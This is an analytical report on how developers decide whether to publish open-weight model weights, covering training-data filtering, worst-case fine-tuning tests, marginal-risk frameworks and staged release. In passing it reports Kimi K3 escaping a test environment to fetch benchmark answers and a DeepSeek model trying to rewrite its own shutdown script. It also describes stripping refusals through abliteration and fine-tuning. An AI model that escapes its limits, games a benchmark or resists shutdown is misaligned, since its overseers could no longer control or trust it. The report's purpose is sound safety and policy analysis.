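Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular facts, such as which changes make a virus more infectious. Scientists discovered these facts by experiment and described them in a fairly small number of papers. A model that wasn't trained on those papers would have trouble working out the facts from general principles, and most of its users will never need that information.

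Hacking is more of a skill than a set of facts. To write an exploit, a model needs much of the same knowledge of memory, networks and operating systems that it needs to write ordinary software. A developer that filtered out everything useful to a hacker would ruin its coding model, which is often its main source of revenue.

Computers also give quick feedback, whereas testing a change to a biological virus takes a laboratory experiment. A model can write an exploit, run it, read the error message and try again thousands of times. Reinforcement learning can build a skill from the attempts that work, even if the training data contains no documents about hacking. The jump in GLM-5.3's exploit writing, which Z.ai attributes entirely to post-training, suggests that models can learn a lot at this stage.

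An attacker can often supply the missing facts as well. In Moonshot's test, for example, the model received the source code of the program it was attacking. Many real targets run open-source software, whose code anyone can download and put in a prompt.

Alibaba's attempt to keep defensive skills and remove offensive ones is sensible, but the skills overlap. To confirm that a flaw is real, a defender often has to write something that triggers it, which is also the first step of an attack. The later steps, such as turning a crash into full control of the machine, are more specialised, and Moonshot's cut may have worked mainly on those.

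Cybersecurity was one of the four subjects in GRAM's second experiment, which measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity text. A model could be bad at predicting a hacking manual and still be good enough at programming to break into a computer, so the results don't show that cybersecurity is as easy to remove as virology.

Dangerous biology can't be perfectly separated from useful biology either. Vaccine developers need some of the same virology as weapon makers. A more capable model may also infer some of the missing facts from harmless ones. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them cleanly.

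### What filtering leaves unsolved

The largest model in these biology and module experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and K3 has about 400 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold conversations or act as agents, and they stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP biology questions. Nobody has shown publicly that filtering would keep dangerous knowledge out of a frontier model as effectively.

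A government laboratory or a well-funded company could also retrain a filtered model by gathering the deleted documents, hiring experts to write what was missing, and training for far longer than 10,000 steps. It could then publish the result. Filtering does more to stop individuals and small groups, who may have the computing power for a short attack but not the data or the expertise.

Filtering does not directly prevent loss of control. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, from tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. In two studies they discuss, models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered models, perhaps because a model must see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

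A willingness to act against one's operators looks like such a tendency. In August, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that K3 had escaped from a test environment and gone online to find the answers to a benchmark. Removing security data might make a model less able to escape, but it would not reduce the tendency to look for shortcuts. Filtering is also least effective at removing hacking, the ability that would most help an AI escape.

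A filter in one developer's model also does not affect anybody else's. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Those hackers do not have to switch to K3.1 Pro, and if a rival leaves the dangerous material in its next model, the hackers can use that one.

In biology, at least, filtering is cheap enough for many developers to adopt, because it adds less than 1% to the cost of training and does no measurable harm to a model's other abilities. Developers give up more when they filter cybersecurity knowledge, because customers who want to check their own code for flaws may prefer a model with a higher cybersecurity score. Customers may also have trouble telling which developers have filtered what. When O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, several leading developers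 had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well the filter worked.

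## How can a developer tell whether releasing the weights is safe?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know what a determined adversary could make the model do, and how much that would add to what people can already do with other models and tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, the larger of these two open-weight models, until it was highly capable in biological and chemical weapons or in hacking. It also examines whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

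If somebody can make the model dangerous, the developer still has to ask whether an equally dangerous model is already available for download.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger by sending harmful requests to the finished model and counting refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will alter it first. Worst-case testing instead measures what a model can do after a skilled adversary has removed its safeguards and trained it further.

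A cheaper version of the test leaves out the further training. Before releasing the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, its developers edited copies of it to stop them refusing requests ("abliterated" them), then tested these copies on weapons, hacking, disinformation and child sexual abuse. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they also gave early access to a security company, a cyber centre in the Swiss defence ministry, and the government's laboratory for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Such testing shows what an ordinary downloader could get out of the model, though a group with money and expertise might get more.

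### What OpenAI tried with gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company attacked the larger one. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, data on dangerous subjects and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few outsiders could match.

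They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and general ability stayed about the same. They then trained one version to answer biology questions with a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles.

They compared the results with a level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this level.

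The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer any of them. The altered version beat the human expert baseline on those questions, but it stayed below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that skill. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered version scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On separate tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, then one of the best open-weight models.

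Extra training helped much less with hacking. The model practised on 264 puzzles, but its score on a separate set of professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. Removing refusals made no difference, because the original model had never refused these tasks. On five simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. The model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge.

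Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could perhaps make that many, but 367 attempts on a live company network would be hard to hide.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even with this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

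The study also contains a disappointing result for data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this cut. Halving the data may leave a model enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the dangerous material altogether.

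### How far can outsiders trust the result?

A developer that tests its own model has an incentive to pass it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's testing methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. Among other changes, it improved a faulty biology test and trained the model on material closer to what that test measures.

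METR was less satisfied with the dividing line itself. OpenAI has not published its criteria for rating a model High. It told METR that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology but did not say what they were. This matters because o3 was close to the line. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so doing slightly worse than o3 leaves little room for error. OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss.

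OpenAI also limited METR to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask about adversaries richer than the one in the study. For example, a biotechnology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and then publish the result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools were simple, and that an adversary might gain more by training the model on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out.

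The choice of comparison models overstates the risk added by releasing gpt-oss in one way and understates it in another. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was. For biology, though, they compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an adversary might get by tricking the public version. This comparison understates how much gpt-oss helped anyone whom the public version's safeguards would have stopped.

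### The baseline has moved

The study's hacking results soon became outdated, because the model had been limited mainly by its general competence at long tasks, and later models are more competent. For example, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in July 2026. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

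A developer releasing a model like gpt-oss today would therefore add almost nothing to what people can already download. Stronger models can also pass the same comparison much more easily than before. A company with a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 could truthfully say that it was no more dangerous than models already available, though a year earlier the same model would have been an enormous advance.

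Developers can also make a model more dangerous after testing it, for example by giving it new tools. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, later training, design, tools or type of release changes. But outsiders will keep inventing better tools and training methods for a downloaded model, so a test can only show what an adversary could do with the methods available at the time.

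### The case for counting only the added risk

The second release question is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
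2. Establish how much of this harm happens or could happen without open-weight models.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters, laws and security software.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could improve the defences to deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A developer can judge the risk of releasing a model's weights by comparing what the model lets people do with what they can already do. Without this comparison, almost any useful model looks dangerous. An open-weight model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, for example, but so can a search engine. If the model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, withholding it protects nobody. The comparison should also include existing defences, since an email filter can catch a fraudulent message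 whether a person or a model wrote it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They say those six had not shown on their own that open-weight models increased the danger, though they do not call the studies wrong. Researchers also disagree partly because one may count the harm a model could help with while another counts only the harm it adds, so they reach different conclusions from the same facts.

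Two cases that Kapoor and colleagues worked through show that the method does not always favour release. They rated the added risk from people using AI to find flaws in software as low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. But they found considerable added risk from people making fake sexual images of real individuals. Open-weight image models can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, they run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and people had already used them to cause real harm.

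The first case is weaker now than it was in early 2024. At that time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search for flaws with open-weight models. In the sixth step, they stated their assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions need checking again after GLM-5.3.

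Kapoor and colleagues also state their method's limits. It does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. It also does not get developers to coordinate with one another, which is a serious gap.

### Ten small additions

Suppose each new open-weight model adds 5% to the existing risk of some kind of attack. Every developer compares its model with the ones already available and finds the increase small enough to accept. After *n* releases, the risk is

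R = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

where R₀ is the risk before the first release. After ten releases, 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63, so the risk has grown by 63%, although no single developer added more than 5% to what it found. After twenty, it has grown by 165%.

The figures are invented, but the problem is real because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases makes open-weight models dangerous even though no single release adds much risk. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

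One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If everyone measured against R₀ and agreed to stop at an increase of 25%, the fifth release would exceed the limit, since 1.05⁵ is about 1.28. But somebody would have to choose the starting date, estimate a total that nobody can measure well, and persuade the fifth developer not to release after four others had.

The fifth developer can reasonably reply that refusing would achieve very little. If the tenth developer in the example refuses, the risk rises by 55% instead of 63%, because the other nine models are still available. If one of those nine is already as capable as the tenth, refusing achieves nothing, and users lose a model that may be cheaper or better in their language.

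This reply is convincing when people can already download an equivalent model, but much weaker when an equivalent is only expected. Ten developers could each say that one of the others was bound to publish soon, and all ten would then release models that none of them would have released alone. Even if a rival releases an equivalent two months later, withholding the weights gives software companies those two months to fix the flaws the model could find, which may be enough.

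*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) builds a model of the costs and benefits of release around the question in its title. A government with its own AI laboratory would lose little if a foreign company kept its weights private. A small criminal group that depends on downloads might lose a lot, unless another open-weight model suits it just as well. A more capable closed model would only partly replace the withheld one, because its developer can refuse the group's requests or close its account.

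Withholding the weights therefore matters most when a developer would be the first to release a model at a new level of danger. The developer cannot justify the release by citing an equivalent model that is already available, and every later developer will be able to cite this release to justify their own.

### Does AI help a beginner in a real laboratory?

Test scores measure a model's knowledge, but researchers have to watch people use the model to find out whether it helps them. Two early studies cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. But carrying out instructions in a laboratory is a different problem from finding them.

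*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had goals and a well-equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The AI models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology were off.

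Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at keeping human cells alive and growing. In that task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also reached that goal about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across all the tasks.

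The models were least reliable when participants had to choose pieces of DNA and the chemicals to join them, and often named the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to copy a technique after seeing someone do it. The AI users lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

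The trial's finding of no significant difference is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from about 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely.

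The trial gives some support, after the fact, to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Participants could use o3, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o3. If o3 and the other models of its time helped beginners only modestly, gpt-oss would probably help them only modestly too.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-5, one of the newest models in the trial, became available to participants only in its last two weeks, and by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. Users now also have more practice with AI, and models are better agents. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They used ordinary models without specialised laboratory software, gave people only four hours of training in using AI, and studied beginners working alone. A trained biologist might get more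 from the same model, because an expert can spot its mistakes.

The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker in some ways. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps, and did not require anyone to combine the steps into one complete project, so success would not have shown that a person could make a weapon.

This kind of evidence will be hard to keep up to date. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out almost six months later, in February 2026. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by four months on average, so by the time the results of a trial of a closed model come out, anyone may be able to download an equally capable model. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights would have been far too short for an eight-week trial.

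### How much testing does each model need?

Proportional evaluation means matching the amount of testing to the risk. OpenAI could afford to spend heavily on attacking its own model, but a university releasing a small model for a regional language cannot, and probably doesn't need to.

Tse and colleagues would decide how much testing a new model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A more capable model should receive the most intensive testing, including an outside audit. A model that is about equal should go through standard tests, and one that is far behind needs only a simplified check. This directs effort at the releases that could add most to the existing risk.

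*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what a test would reveal against the burden it puts on the developer. A large company can bear more than a small one, and a company that is short of time because it chose an early launch date has a weaker excuse for testing less. If nobody has estimated a model's risk, the developer can choose a first test based on the model's training data, methods and likely number of users, then move to more demanding tests if the results are worrying.

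Testing by tiers is sensible, but tiers defined only by distance from the frontier have the same weakness as marginal risk. As the best closed models improve, a model "far behind" them can still be more dangerous than anything that existed two years earlier. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues. So the tiers also need some fixed limits. For example, a model that might help a beginner make a biological weapon should get the full worst-case test however far behind the frontier it is.

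Too little testing is currently much more common than too much. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that current practice, designed mostly for closed models, misses risks specific to open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four approaches they propose, and most met none.

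### Does loss of control belong in these tests?

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss covered biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement, the third danger the company tracks, because gpt-oss was far from OpenAI's High level and they doubted a little more training would change this. Kapoor and colleagues' framework covers only deliberate misuse and excludes AI takeover scenarios.

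Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, for lack of evidence. Their argument about marginal risk is persuasive up to a point. Publishing the weights does not by itself make a model more inclined to resist its operators, and if a closed model would behave just as badly, the release has not created the problem.

However, the same guide tells developers to suspend a release if the model crosses certain "red lines", including some for loss of control. This is consistent, because a developer can doubt that release makes a model harder to control and still want to know whether the model is controllable before making an irreversible decision.

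Kimi K3's escape from a test environment showed that loss of control is already worth testing for. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores models on a combination of harmful motives, the ability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, below the level at which loss of control becomes a substantial concern. Larger models and those that reason at length tended to score higher, but among the most capable models, the order of the scores no longer matched the order of ability. A developer therefore can't judge the risk from a model's size or general test scores.

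Two models can also get similar scores for different reasons, as Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 did. The reason matters more once the weights are public, because careless fine-tuning could give harmful motives to a model that scored low for lack of them. A low score may last longer if the model can't do much harm, at least until someone connects it to better tools.

To find out whether release itself adds to the risk, a developer could give the same model the same tasks twice, once behind the provider's usual filters and once as a download without them, and see whether it resists shutdown or breaks out of its limits more often without the filters. Filters that look for dangerous requests might make no difference, because a model can misbehave during a harmless task such as tidying a folder. The developer should also repeat the test after some ordinary fine-tuning, since many people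 who download the model will alter it before using it. Tse and colleagues warn that models are getting better at telling when they are being tested, so good behaviour in any such test may not carry over to real use.

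## How do developers decide whether and how to release weights?

Testing gives a developer a rough idea of how much harm people could do with a model. The developer then has to decide who gets access to it and how much access they get.

### Between a closed service and a free download

| Form of access | What users can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Send requests and get answers | Filter, monitor, ban, repair and withdraw |
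| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train the model on their own data | The same, but users may train refusals away |
| Research access | Also study the weights and internal activity | Choose the researchers and end their access |
| Gated download | Run and alter their own copy | Choose who receives a copy |
| Full release | Run, alter and pass on their own copy | Publish updates |

Hosted fine-tuning preserves much of what people want from open weights. Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, offers it through a service called Tinker. Customers choose the data and the training procedure, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company's July 2026 proposal, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, ranks hosted fine-tuning as riskier than an ordinary hosted service but safer than publishing the weights, because the company can still monitor customers and cut them off. A hospital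 could adapt a model this way, but it would have to send its discharge letters to another company, which many hospitals want to avoid.

One reason to release weights is that outside researchers can then scrutinize the model. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights. For instance, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses. Supervised access to a closed model's internals could support similar work, but only by people the developer thought to invite.

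A gated download goes only to approved users, but any of them can leak the weights. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, and the weights were on the open internet within about a week. If each approved group has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 groups and 63% with 200. Gating can therefore work for a short list of trusted laboratories, but it's a poor way to serve thousands of companies. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* nevertheless suggests that developers may eventually have to restrict the weights of some advanced models to verified users.

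Encryption might make gating more reliable. Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypting a model's weights so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step. The hospital could then keep its letters on its own machines while the developer kept some control over who used the model. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a frontier model.

A developer can also host a model first and publish the weights later. Users only have to wait longer for the weights, and the benefit to the developer depends on what it and everyone else do in the meantime.

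### What should happen before the weights come out?

Thinking Machines gives each stage of a staged release a purpose. Defenders get early access to the hosted model so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model and build tools with it. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers study the weights. The public gets monitored access, which lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model while there is still time to respond.

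Monitoring public access before a weight release probably reveals less about misuse than it seems to, because someone who is planning a serious attack and knows the weights will be released has good reason to wait for them. The developer will mostly catch people who are careless or in a hurry.

The company also admits that defenders need to work with capable models to build defences, but that widening access lets in more people who could do harm. The stages also have to follow one another quickly, or defenders will be preparing for a model that others have already overtaken.

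Thinking Machines proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports and reconsidering as defences improve, but it does not promise that every model will reach the last stage. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without those criteria, a developer could call almost any schedule a staged release.

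The company's own first release, Inkling, was an easy case. The model has 975 billion parameters and was not at the frontier. Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests. The altered copies did no better on weapons and hacking tasks than existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. Apollo Research, one of the four, looked for loss-of-control behaviours such as scheming and sabotage.

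Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights immediately but withheld those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in mid-July. It released Inkling-Small's weights by the end of the month. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card, the document describing a model and its tests, much shorter than those American laboratories usually provide.

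### How Z.ai staged GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was a harder case because it was much better than earlier open-weight models at writing exploits. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai cited the danger of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened the hosted service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Three of the eight people who wrote this account work for Z.ai, so it is partly the company's description of its own conduct.

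The order follows Thinking Machines' plan closely, but the process took only about two weeks. That may be long enough for a security company to try the model on its own products, but most organisations need more time to install the resulting fixes. A hospital that updates its systems once a month might not have installed any updates in that time.

The order of events is also weak evidence of how Z.ai made the decision. If it had already promised to release the weights, its partners' findings could have changed when it released them but perhaps not whether it did. A staged release is a real test only if the developer would stop when the results were bad enough. To commit itself to stopping, a developer has to say in advance which results would make it stop.

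### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues tried to supply such criteria in their November 2026 framework. It starts from "red lines", which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. They took both from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. To judge how close a release comes to a red line, a developer considers four dimensions together:

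- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model, and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm, including malicious users, human error and the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes the harm possible, especially the abilities an attacker would otherwise lack.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

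The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than the society can absorb.

Each of the first three dimensions looks worse when the weights are public. The deployment environment could be anything from a bank to a gang's rented server, with no filters that the developer controls. The range of threat sources widens because a release reaches every kind of user. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like the developer's own. The relevant capability is whatever the strongest of these groups could get out of the weights.

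For this reason, the danger threshold for an open-weight model should be lower than for a hosted one. Suppose a developer scores hacking ability out of 100 and decides it can safely host models that score up to 70, because its filters and monitoring reduce the risk. Without those protections, it might set the limit for publishing weights at 50. A model that scores 60 would then be safe enough to host but not to release. These numbers are invented. Tse and colleagues give none, and they ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension.

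The result places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even from altered copies |
| Yellow | Restrict or stage access while evaluation continues |
| Red | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

Open-weight models differ most from closed ones in the yellow zone, because the usual ways of managing a yellow-zone risk, such as identity checks, filters and monitoring, stop working once someone downloads the weights. In practice, a developer with a yellow-zone model withholds the weights or gives them to only a few people until something changes. The developer might remove the dangerous ability or find that it had overestimated the risk, or better defences might become available. If it publishes the weights later without any such change, it has only delayed the risk.

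Because the framework takes resilience into account, the same model could be too dangerous to publish in one year and acceptable in a later one, after software companies have fixed the flaws it could find. Publishing weights can itself strengthen resilience by giving defenders a model they can run and adapt. But resilience is the hardest part of the framework to apply, and Tse and colleagues do not say whose resilience should count. Published weights can be downloaded in any country, including those with weak defences. A developer that judged resilience by the best-protected banks would underestimate the harm to a small clinic that runs ten-year-old software.

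### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), people have described it as China's first such policy designed specifically for open-weight release. DeepSeek did not give up open release or announce that it would close any particular model. Like Tse and colleagues, it treated the choice as mainly about which channel to use and under what conditions.

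DeepSeek requires separate approvals to host a model and to publish its weights. For both, it considers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers, and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek defines loss of control to cover self-replication, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

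For each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the protections available in each release channel can make the risk acceptable. The last answer can differ between channels because filters protect only the hosted version, so one model can get two different decisions.

刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to. A model's inclinations before release are less informative if its weights will be public, because fine-tuning can change them.

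DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each risk area by comparing it with the current best open-weight model and leading closed models available through a hosted service.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
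| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A model's general ranking does not affect its level. This is sensible because a model that is mediocre overall may still be unusually good at finding software flaws. For the red-line analysis, DeepSeek uses the same *Framework 2.0* as Tse and colleagues. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that this covers five types of red line, defined by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot tried removing a dangerous ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

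### Testing without the filters

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model in all four risk areas with its service filters switched off. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4-Pro model. The results came out on 25 November and show why testing without filters matters. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

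This is some evidence that releasing weights can make loss of control more likely, which Tse and colleagues had doubted. Filters prevented about 70% of the attempts, and a downloaded model doesn't come with them. The evidence is limited, because trying to edit a script in a test is far from escaping human control, and someone running the model at home could install a filter too. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't judge how controllable a downloaded model will be from how its hosted version behaves.

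However, testing a model with its filters off is weaker than the worst-case testing OpenAI did on gpt-oss, because the model keeps its refusal training and gets no further training in hacking or biology. A developer that runs only this test may underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the downloaded model.

### When a rival's release changes the level

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 70. The new model would be L2 in cyber because it beats the best open model but not the best closed one. DeepSeek would then have to carry out a red-line analysis, reduce the risk, consider a staged release and get the committee's approval.

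A month later, while the committee is still deliberating, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 75. DeepSeek's model now scores below the best open-weight model, so it is L1 and needs only the standard evaluation, even though its capabilities have not changed.

Let *c* be the model's score in one risk area, *o* the best open score and *f* the best closed score. The model is L1 if *c* < *o*, L2 if *o* ≤ *c* < *f*, and L3 if *c* ≥ *f*. As new models come out, *o* and *f* rise while *c* stays the same, so a finished model's level can fall but almost never rises. If progress continues, every model ends up at L1.

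This is reasonable because DeepSeek would prevent little harm by withholding a model weaker than one already available. A model that is more capable than existing downloadable models in even one risk area is always at least L2, so the policy directs the most scrutiny to the releases where withholding the model would prevent the most harm.

But the rival may have published without testing anything. In that case, the least cautious developer has lowered the requirements for a more careful one. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but here it operates through the careful developer's own rules. A company with an L2 model also has a reason to wait for another developer to release first, so that it can skip the extra analysis.

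The argument that an L1 release adds little risk also depends on attackers being able to use the rival's model just as easily. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Kimi K3. If a model of that size scored just below K3 at hacking, it would be L1, even though far more people could run it. Thinking Machines dealt with this better when it assessed Inkling, asking both whether the model was more dangerous than existing ones and whether it made a harmful ability easier to use.

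Scores on different tests can also put one model at two levels in the same risk area. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it reported that the model scored well below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on ExploitBench but slightly above it on CyberGym. If Mythos 5 were the closed reference, GLM-5.3 would be L2 in cyber by the first test and L3 by the second. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so its experts would have to decide which test mattered more. This lets them make a sensible choice, but a company under commercial pressure could choose whichever test suited it.

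The closed reference depends on which models companies offer through hosted services. If OpenAI or Anthropic releases a much stronger model this way, an L3 model at DeepSeek can become L2. If they keep their best models private, *f* stays lower and DeepSeek's rules stay stricter. American companies' decisions about whom to sell access to could therefore affect which weights DeepSeek releases.

Requiring the red-line analysis at every level, at least for biology and cyber, would partly remedy this. Currently, an L1 model can skip the only step that assesses how dangerous it is in absolute terms. The level could still determine who must approve the release and how much outside testing it needs. The analysis would often be quick, because DeepSeek could reuse work on a similar model. Occasionally it would show that the best open-weight model was already too dangerous. DeepSeek could not recall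 that model, but it could decline to publish a smaller and cheaper one like it.

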